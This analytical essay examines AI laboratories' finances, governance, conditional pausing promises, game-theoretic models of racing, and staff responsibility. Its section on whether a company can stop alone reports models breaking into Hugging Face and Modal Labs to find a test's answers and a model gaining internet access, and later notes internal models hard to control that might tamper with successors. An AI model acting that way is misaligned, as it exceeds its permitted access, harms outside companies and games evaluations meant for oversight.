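Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than Amodei led investors to expect. He once predicted up to $70 billion of revenue in 2028. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power.

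Computing power is by far the largest expense for a laboratory, which needs it to train models, run experiments and serve customers. By early November Anthropic had committed to paying $895.4 billion for it, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, although Anthropic's customers can cut their spending quickly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, make its debts due early and cut off its access to computing power.

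A rough calculation shows how long Anthropic could pause before the payments used up its cash. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. If it paused, kept all its customers and had no other costs, revenue of $68 billion a year would leave a gap of $22 billion, and its cash would last six years. If rivals with better models took half of its customers, the gap would be $56 billion and the cash would last a little over two years. Salaries and other costs would shorten both periods, while money from the flotation would lengthen them.

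On these numbers, Anthropic could afford to pause for several months, perhaps a year, but not for the almost six years that Gan's common rule would take, unless its rivals also paused or its suppliers agreed to wait.

Hiring adds to the pressure. Nearly all employees hold shares, so a fall in the share price cuts their pay and means the company has to offer recruits more shares to match a rival's offer. Researchers also want to work with the best models, so a company that slowed down could lose some of the people it needs to make its models safe, though it might also attract people like Jacob Coxon, who left because the industry was going too fast.

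### Who can choose safety over profit

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, Anthropic says it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors can therefore lawfully delay a profitable model on grounds of safety, but the duty to balance also gives them room to choose profit. Anthropic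 acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form doesn't make directors answerable to anyone except shareholders.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address that problem. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect a majority of the board through a single special share. Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not a safety body.

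The trust's majority on the board was also weaker than it looked. Before the flotation, the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four had been vacant since May. In early October, the directors it had chosen therefore held only three of the six occupied seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive, Amodei, would normally break a tie. The trustees could have regained their majority at any time by filling the vacant seat.

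The seven founders control almost every other shareholder vote. A company they own together holds one share with 50.1% of the votes. If most of the founders can't agree how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if that company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders can give away nearly all their other shares without losing this control, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

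Public shareholders have almost no say. Amazon and Google hold large stakes, mainly in non-voting shares. So if Amodei and the board decide to withhold a model for a year, ordinary investors can sell their shares or complain, but they can't vote him out.

It is less clear who could remove the trustees. The trust's agreement was still unpublished on 7 October. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that said a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had a power of termination. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. If he is right, the only people who can override the financially disinterested trustees have a great deal of money in the company. Most of them also joined because they cared about safety, so they could use this power to favor either their financial interests or safety.

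On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, they must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which is also a public benefit corporation. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and one of its committees can halt a release.

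The terms may not last. A critic told *Fortune* that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change it. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in October that people expected OpenAI to go public in 2027.

OpenAI's experience also shows that a legal power can be of little practical use. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had the right to remove him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price.

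That dispute wasn't openly about whether to release a dangerous model, and staff might side with a board that explained itself better. Still, a trustee or director who wants to stop a launch needs a majority of votes, enough engineers who will stay afterwards, and a company that can still pay them.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic could have made the choice easier by warning investors that it might give up profit for safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company did warn investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine this work or affect the training of later models. The harm from a catastrophe might be too great for the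 whole insurance industry to cover.

Anthropic was fairly direct about the conflict between speed and safety. It told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. Mills quotes it as saying that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. This warning doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping if that happens.

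Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. By his reading, the company's central plan is recursive self-improvement, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve this. It also won't slow its work unless others do. Investors who believed this have bought shares in a company that expects to carry out recursive self-improvement, which its own researchers fear most.

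Companies include warnings in a prospectus largely to protect themselves, since investors who knew about a risk can't easily sue over it later. That makes the warnings weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. It also makes them useful if Anthropic does decide to hold back, because the company can reply to shareholders who complain about a delayed model that it told them its products might end humanity before they bought shares.

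In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and suggests a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus is meant for people deciding whether to buy, so the imbalance isn't Anthropic's fault. But as a result, the people legally entitled to the most detailed warning are investors, who chose to take the risk.

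In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of the company's duty to humanity. The first-day price shows little sign of that. Perhaps investors think safety is good for business, or they may not expect Anthropic ever to make an expensive choice for the sake of safety.

### Pressure a company chose

Suppose a man buys a house that he can pay for only by working every weekend. When his daughter asks him to come to her football match on Saturday, he can truthfully say that he can't afford to. But he chose the house, and if he knew when he bought it that she played on Saturdays, the mortgage is only a partial excuse for missing the match, even though it explains why he has to work.

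Anthropic faces competition regardless of what contracts it signs, because customers can leave if Google releases a much better model. But it chose to promise suppliers $895 billion, some of which it must pay whatever happens. It had written in 2023 that it might one day have to tell the world that alignment was practically impossible. A company that takes this possibility seriously could pay more for contracts it can cancel, build up a reserve to cover a long pause, or grow more slowly.

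Anthropic's best defence is that it would have lost its place at the frontier if it had taken these precautions. It had already bought too little computing power once, which led to the expensive third quarter. If a careful company can do good only from the frontier, then the financial commitments are necessary. But in that case, the reason to keep going is the argument that careful developers should lead. Anthropic can't count its commitments as a separate reason, because it took them on to stay in the lead.

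The flotation is harder to present as a necessity. Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion of it, or its equivalent, on hand. It needed more only to meet its spending commitments. Its founders also sold shares to the public without giving the buyers the votes to make them move faster. If the founders release a model that their safety staff wanted to hold back, they can't say that shareholders forced them to. They might be able to say that suppliers did, depending on what the contracts allow and what the founders believed about the danger when they signed them.

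## Promises to slow down if others do

Leaders of AI companies seldom promise to stop. More often they promise conditional restraint, which means slowing or pausing only if rivals verifiably do the same. Unilateral restraint means slowing, pausing or withholding a model regardless of what rivals do.

A conditional promise requires nothing of a company until the condition is met. If two companies each promise to slow down once the other has, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises. Such promises matter only if somebody can tell when the condition is met and the companies would still want to slow down at that point.

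### What a company gains by cheating

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A is one point better off racing, and the same goes for B. They both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

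A small change to the payoffs produces an assurance game, in which each company prefers to slow down if it is sure the other will too.

| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). A should therefore slow down if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. An inspector who can show each company that the other has slowed down solves the problem.

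In the prisoner's dilemma, an inspector is much less useful, because a company that learns its rival has slowed down still gains by racing. Inspection helps only if the rival can retaliate. Suppose the companies make this choice every month for a year, and B starts racing as soon as it catches A cheating. If A keeps its word, it earns 36 points. If it cheats from the start and B takes *k* months to notice, it earns 4*k* + (12 − *k*), which is less than 36 if B notices in less than eight months.

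More generally, B has to notice the cheating within two-thirds of the time left. Near the end of a race, B can't notice in time, and companies that expect cheating at the end have less reason to slow down earlier. This is especially worrying with AI because the last stretch, when AI systems do most of the research, could decide who wins. An agreement covering that stretch would need an outside penalty, such as a fine or the loss of access to chips.

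The companies' beliefs about how dangerous racing is partly determine which game they are in. In the first table, suppose that racing while B slows down adds a chance *q* of a catastrophe that leaves A with nothing. Racing is then worth 4 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 3 if *q* is above 25%. A company that believes the added risk is that high is in an assurance game. Gan's three companies stayed in a prisoner's dilemma even at a 75% risk, because the prize for winning outweighed the danger each company added by racing.

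### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

AI company employees tried to make conditional restraint possible in their July 2026 statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement says that companies and countries are under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development, and that the world lacks the tools to set a common pace. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

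The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause, only the option of one.

The list had 1,134 signatures when akrolsmir copied it on 28 July, the day it appeared. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic staff, 330 from OpenAI staff, 191 from Google staff, 62 from Meta staff and 18 from elsewhere. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, was conspicuously absent, which matters because a conditional promise can fail if a single rival is missing.

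According to Axios, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Signing with their employers' backing may still have taken the signers some courage, but it is weaker evidence of conviction than signing something their employers opposed.

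Nate Soares thought the text was far too soft. It opens by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this isn't guaranteed. He replied that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would admire engineers who began by praising the commute. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but thought this was deliberate and wise, because it let people with very different fears sign.

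### Seventy reasons for signing

Seventy of the signers on akrolsmir's list added a public comment. The table counts each comment once, under the reason its writer stressed most.

| Main reason | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The problem needs joint or international action | 15 | Countries protected the ozone layer by treaty (Ullas Gargi, Meta) |
| AI is outrunning safety work or human control | 14 | Safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks (Ethan Perez, Anthropic) |
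| Rivalry pushes everyone on, or stops anyone slowing alone | 12 | Nobody can do this unless everyone does (Saul Reynolds-Haertle, Anthropic) |
| The world should prepare the option before it needs it | 9 | A planned slowdown would be better than a panicked one (Danny Sawyer, Google) |
| Governments or the public should have more say | 8 | Capital markets alone mustn't shape the technology (Toby Scales, Google) |
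| Society needs time to adapt | 7 | People spent ages building laws to govern human intelligence (Shantanu Jain, OpenAI) |
| No specific reason | 5 | "Think of all we love" (Ali Egal, Anthropic) |

Several comments fit more than one row. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for instance, wrote about democracy, competition, transparency and verification, and counts here under the public's say. Moving a few comments wouldn't change the main result, that 27 of the 70 gave rivalry or the need for joint action as their main reason. No comment asked the writer's own employer to slow down alone or offered to stop working on AI. Swante Scholz came closest to criticising an employer, worrying that Google was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

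The signers disagreed about what should happen next. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to begin designing a mechanism voluntarily, before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks were too serious for voluntary commitments and wanted binding rules at once. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement" and was wary of both companies writing their own rules and governments using the technology. Dylan Moore of OpenAI didn't want America to slow down while its competitors kept going. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had already shown it wanted to cooperate.

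These are the views of a small, self-selected group. Only 6% of the signers commented, and the signers were about 4% of staff at the three largest companies. Meta is heavily overrepresented, since its 62 signers wrote 14 of the comments while Anthropic's 533 wrote 22. All but five commenters gave their names, knowing that their employers could read the comments. They had also just read in the statement that competition was the problem, which probably led some of them to repeat it. The counts show which reasons insiders will give in public, but they are weak evidence of how common each reason is among their colleagues.

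### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to unilaterally pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the argument that careful developers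 should lead, and it has the same weakness, since Anthropic is the judge of who is careful. The policy also acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise before rivals had tested it.

In its place, the company made promises that depend on its competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

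- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The appendix promises no delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it wanted to prepare for. The second promise fits an assurance game well, but Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough and warns that it often won't have enough information. The promise would no longer bind Anthropic if it couldn't see what even one other company was doing.

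The change had some benefits. A limited promise that a company keeps is better than a sweeping one that it abandons under pressure. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, outside reviewers may publish their disagreements, and the board must approve changes to the policy. Even so, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, about once a month. Those revisions kept the promises about competitors, but other companies can hardly rely on promises that Anthropic can rewrite so often.

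### What the companies did in 2026

| Date | What happened | Unilateral? | Cost to the company | How long it lasted | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | No, it made restraint conditional | None | Still in force in July, after four revisions | Outside reviewers of its risk reports, but Anthropic judges the conditions |
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts its Mythos model to selected users | Yes | Lost sales | No fixed end, though newer models were in use by June | Those users could test the model, but not see its use inside Anthropic |
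| 4 June | Anthropic calls for the option of a shared pause | No | None directly | Nothing to time | Nothing to check |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some reinforcement learning | Yes | Lost training time | Two weeks | No known outside inspector |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Yes | Lost training and research time | 11 days | No known outside inspector |
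| 29 September | Company leaders sign a White House accord | No, it was joint | Controls and audits, but no delay | No end date | Outside auditors and board committees |

The restricted release of Mythos is the best known of these, and it did some good. Anthropic says the model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, who struggled to repair them fast enough. But Anthropic's own researchers were using Mythos in March, before the public had heard of it. Although withholding a model from customers makes misuse harder, it doesn't slow the research that leads to the next model, and Mythos may have sped that research up.

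The June essay, "When AI builds itself", describes how fast that research was moving. The length of the tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling about every four months. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of computing power, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

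Anthropic concluded, as quoted in Scientific American, that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) turned this into a call for a global pause, but the essay was more cautious. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the company would support a coordinated international pause only under certain conditions.

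### Whether a company can stop alone

OpenAI's pauses followed real failures. In July, its models broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had weakened the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. According to The Decoder, they chose Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the test's answers. Axios reports that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and Altman said the company had paused model training.

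Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level until it could build better controls. OpenAI didn't confirm that the incident had crossed the threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether it was keeping that promise or making an emergency repair.

Axios reported the August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI said in its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

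These pauses show that a company can stop alone, at least for a couple of weeks. OpenAI did so and remained one of the three leading companies. Anthropic was forced into a similar pause. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, and it suspended both models entirely for several weeks. Its revenue still grew 45% in the third quarter, but officials had also delayed OpenAI's competing model, so customers had fewer alternatives than if Anthropic had stopped by choice.

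Short pauses also set a company back only a little. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, an 11-day pause leaves a company about 6% behind where it would have been. After a four-month pause, its rivals' models could handle tasks twice as long as its own could. Gan's companies would together choose to pause for almost six years, far longer than one of them could manage alone.

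OpenAI also had a selfish reason to pause, because its models had broken into other companies and it had to stop that from happening again. None of its pauses was a response to AI in general advancing too fast. Most of the benefit of that kind of pause would go to other people.

The defensible version of the claim is that no company can stop alone for long. That may excuse a company for not halting for years, but not for saying it can't spend another three weeks testing a model.

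### From a slower pace to self-policing

Demands for a slowdown came from several sources in early September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, state lawmakers behind three frontier safety laws called on all the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government.

Eight days later Dario Amodei, who in January had called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models (Amodei, 2026). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed publicly, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). If the four men meant it, they were in something like an assurance game and needed a way to check on each other. But that same month OpenAI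 began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, despite its "critical" cybersecurity rating.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) said the industry shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A common speed limit favors whoever is ahead when it begins, which gives the others a reason to distrust the leader's proposal. An agreement could address this by letting those behind catch up to a fixed level before everyone slows.

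The accord that the leaders signed at the White House on 29 September did not limit how fast companies could develop AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signers as President Trump, Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create board committees to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." When Brockman signed, OpenAI's most capable models were still in their 11-day pause, so the company was already doing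 more on its own than the accord required of any signer.

The auditors could still matter later, because a conditional promise needs someone who can inspect every company, and the accord at least established that outsiders should do this. Their usefulness depends largely on what they may examine, since checking that a company follows its own controls is very different from checking how fast it is training its next model.

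*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes five principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles include evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such evaluators could notice a secret training run within days, easily early enough that cheating would not be worth the risk during most of the race.

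*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, suggested that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause the relevant work and notify other developers, who would pause similar work until precautions were in place. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Under this scheme, the Hugging Face breach might have led Anthropic and Google to pause similar work too, and OpenAI would have had less to lose by reporting it.

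### Models too dangerous to release

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

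OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's point is important because an internal model can still do the company's research, and a misaligned one could tamper with its successor. Keeping a model internal protects against criminals who would misuse it and rivals who would copy it, but it also hides how far the company has advanced from anyone trying to verify a slowdown. In July, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had warned in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier" that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities out of sight. If companies stop releasing their best models, each will know less about what the others have, and an agreement that depends on mutual confidence will be harder to reach.

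Neither reply committed its company to anything. "May slow down" is weaker than even a conditional promise because it doesn't specify a condition.

### Pledges by researchers

Researchers could make conditional promises of their own. Physicists tried this in early 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America and Europe to keep quiet about results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Some were willing to hold back if everyone else did. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris insisted on publishing, and the Americans then published too, as the historian Spencer Weart recounted in *Scientists with a Secret*.

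Biologists had more success in 1974. Paul Berg and ten colleagues announced that they were putting off certain experiments in splicing DNA and asked scientists everywhere to join them. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied until a conference the next February replaced the pause with safety rules. Berg's group paused first, which is a good way to start in an assurance game. But the biologists had no trillion-dollar companies to answer to, and they lost little by waiting a few months.

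An AI researcher could combine the two approaches by signing a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed. Economists call this an assurance contract, and some crowdfunding sites use the same arrangement, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. She might promise to stop training more capable models once half of the people doing that work at each leading company have promised the same. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until then, so that nobody risks her job over a pledge that never takes effect.

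Such a pledge would also answer a researcher's excuse that someone else would do the work if she stopped, because many of the people best able to replace her would stop at the same time. It would have to forbid signatories from doing the same work elsewhere. It would also need a clear definition of a more capable model, and someone to decide when to lift the pause.

Recruiting people for a pledge would probably be hard. Signers of the July statement didn't have to give up anything, and only about 4% of staff at the three largest companies signed. A pledge limited to the people who train the largest models would need far fewer signers, and several of those people signed the July statement, including Anthropic's head of pretraining.

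OpenAI's staff showed how strong a joint threat can be when they forced the board to take Altman back in 2023. But they were protecting shares that many of them were about to sell, whereas people who pledged to stop would be acting together against their financial interests.

Researchers may also be losing the power to make such a threat. A company whose engineers write its code can't train a new model if they all stop work. But by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. If AI systems take over the rest of the research, a company might carry on with only the few people who refused to sign.

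## How staff divide, accept or refuse responsibility

A researcher who pledges to stop work has accepted some responsibility for what her company builds. In a large organisation it is easy to feel no such responsibility, because a disaster can happen even when everyone does their job. Suppose a laboratory releases a model, and a stranger uses it to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. One engineer had made the training run 5% faster without seeing a biology question. The safety team had run every test that company policy required, and the model had passed. The executive who approved the release had relied on the safety team's report. The board had approved the policy two years earlier, when models were much less capable in biology.

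When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Suppose someone in another country uses an AI model to cause harm months after its release. An engineer who built the model could treat safety as the safety team's job, but that team couldn't stop the release. The executive who could stop it knew only what he had read in a report. Each of their jobs was too narrow to take in the whole danger, and none of them had met the person who caused the harm.

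*No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the obstacles to holding anyone accountable for AI into nine categories. It describes how, when roles, teams and levels of management share responsibility, nobody can identify one person who has to answer for what happened. But as with Parfit's two shooters, sharing a wrong with others doesn't excuse anyone, so the engineer may be partly to blame even if no court or board could single her out.

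### What AI researchers say when asked

In a 2023 study in the journal AI and Ethics, a philosopher and two sociologists asked AI researchers how they saw their own responsibility. They held seven focus groups of about 90 minutes each with 21 professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students at a German research cluster. The participants did basic research, mostly on computer vision and robotics.

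Many researchers struggled to say what their work might do to society. When asked for the best possible outcome, one professor hoped for a better match between models and experiments. Another answered "none, absolutely none" when asked about their personal role in making the results beneficial.

Participants said that before publication it was too early to know what would come of their research, and that after publication other people controlled it. By that reasoning, the researcher is not responsible at either stage. One professor said that even if 99 out of 100 scientists try to avoid doing wrong, the hundredth is enough to force the others to react. When a colleague worried about governments using emotion recognition for surveillance, a postdoctoral researcher replied that it would be worse to leave the technology to private companies. This resembles the argument that careful developers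 should lead, applied to a university project.

The participants readily accepted duties about their own conduct, such as working hard, publishing openly and treating experimental subjects properly, but were much less willing to accept responsibility for what others did with their results. Duties about conduct are easier to accept because a researcher can meet them whatever happens afterwards. But at least one professor thought individual behaviour still mattered, as when someone gives up meat or driving.

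The interviewers worked at the same cluster, and doctoral students had to answer in front of their supervisors, so some people may have been guarded. The study covered only eight of about 40 projects, and its results may not hold elsewhere.

For "Dislocated Accountabilities in the 'AI Supply Chain'" (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects, most of whom built software by combining parts that others had made. The engineers often thought they lacked the power to address the questions in ethics guidelines, or that doing so wasn't their job, and assumed that it belonged to whoever handled the software before or after them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the danger that people will take responsibility only for the components they control and so overlook harm elsewhere. In *Ethically Aligned Design of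 Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers placed the main responsibility on users, regardless of how responsibly the developers themselves behaved.

None of these studies covers a frontier laboratory, and apparently no one has yet asked staff at one the same questions. Field and colleagues interviewed a few of them, but about risk. The German findings may not apply to them, because a roboticist can honestly say that her work is decades from use, while a pretraining engineer at Anthropic may see hers on sale within months. Colleagues have also told the engineer that her work could kill everyone, so she can't claim that nobody foresaw the harm. If she wants an excuse, she has to point more to her narrow role or to the company's rivals.

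### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people who think of themselves as decent can do harm without feeling guilty. He described eight ways people keep their conscience from applying to their own conduct, which he called mechanisms of moral disengagement.

| Mechanism | How it works | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | A worthy purpose makes the harm seem right | Saying that a careful company has to get there first |
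| Euphemistic labelling | Mild words hide what happened | Calling a model's break-in at another company an "incident" |
| Advantageous comparison | Worse conduct makes one's own look good | Pointing out that rivals test their models less |
| Displacement of responsibility | Someone in authority, or outside pressure, made the decision | Saying that executives choose what to train and the market forces their hand |
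| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people took part that nobody feels to blame | Saying that thousands of people worked on the model |
| Disregarding consequences | The person avoids learning about the harm | Preferring not to think about policy because it is distressing |
| Dehumanisation | The victims seem less than human | Calling humans "the monkeys" |
| Blaming the victim | The victims brought it on themselves | Blaming users for trusting a chatbot that the company had told them might be wrong |

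The last two fit the fear of extinction badly, because the victims would include the researcher and her children.

A critic can find one of Bandura's mechanisms in almost any defence of an AI company, but that doesn't prove anyone is deceiving themselves. A doctor who recommends chemotherapy also says that it serves a worthy purpose and that the cancer would be worse, and she is usually right. Bandura was explaining how people live with doing harm, but a careful laboratory's staff and critics disagree about whether it does more harm than good. An employee who says that rivals test less may likewise be right. Better evidence of self-deception would be an employee who keeps repeating that claim after learning that it is false, or who avoids finding out whether it is true.

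People who leave can also disengage from responsibility. A researcher who resigns may feel that the danger is now the fault of those who stayed, even though the company still uses the methods she invented.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon did pretraining research at OpenAI for more than two years before joining Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, he announced on social media that he had resigned, and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

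Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the researcher criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that this reasoning is Anthropic's founding argument, and that the researcher was leaving because of it.

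According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't say it was fake. He thought private companies shouldn't decide alone to develop such powerful systems, and wrote that the final stage "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its office chat). He suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, and asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions. Forlini's (2026) complaint that he never said what people were supposed to do therefore isn't quite fair.

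He told Curi and Caputo that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people inside the company justify pushing on. So he was accusing Anthropic of taking an unacceptable gamble rather than breaking its own rules. Outsiders can judge that accusation without secret documents.

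Anthropic's employees had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested, and Coxon left after four. His first shares would have vested around November, the month the company went public. Giving them up is good evidence that he meant what he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but he attacked both companies.

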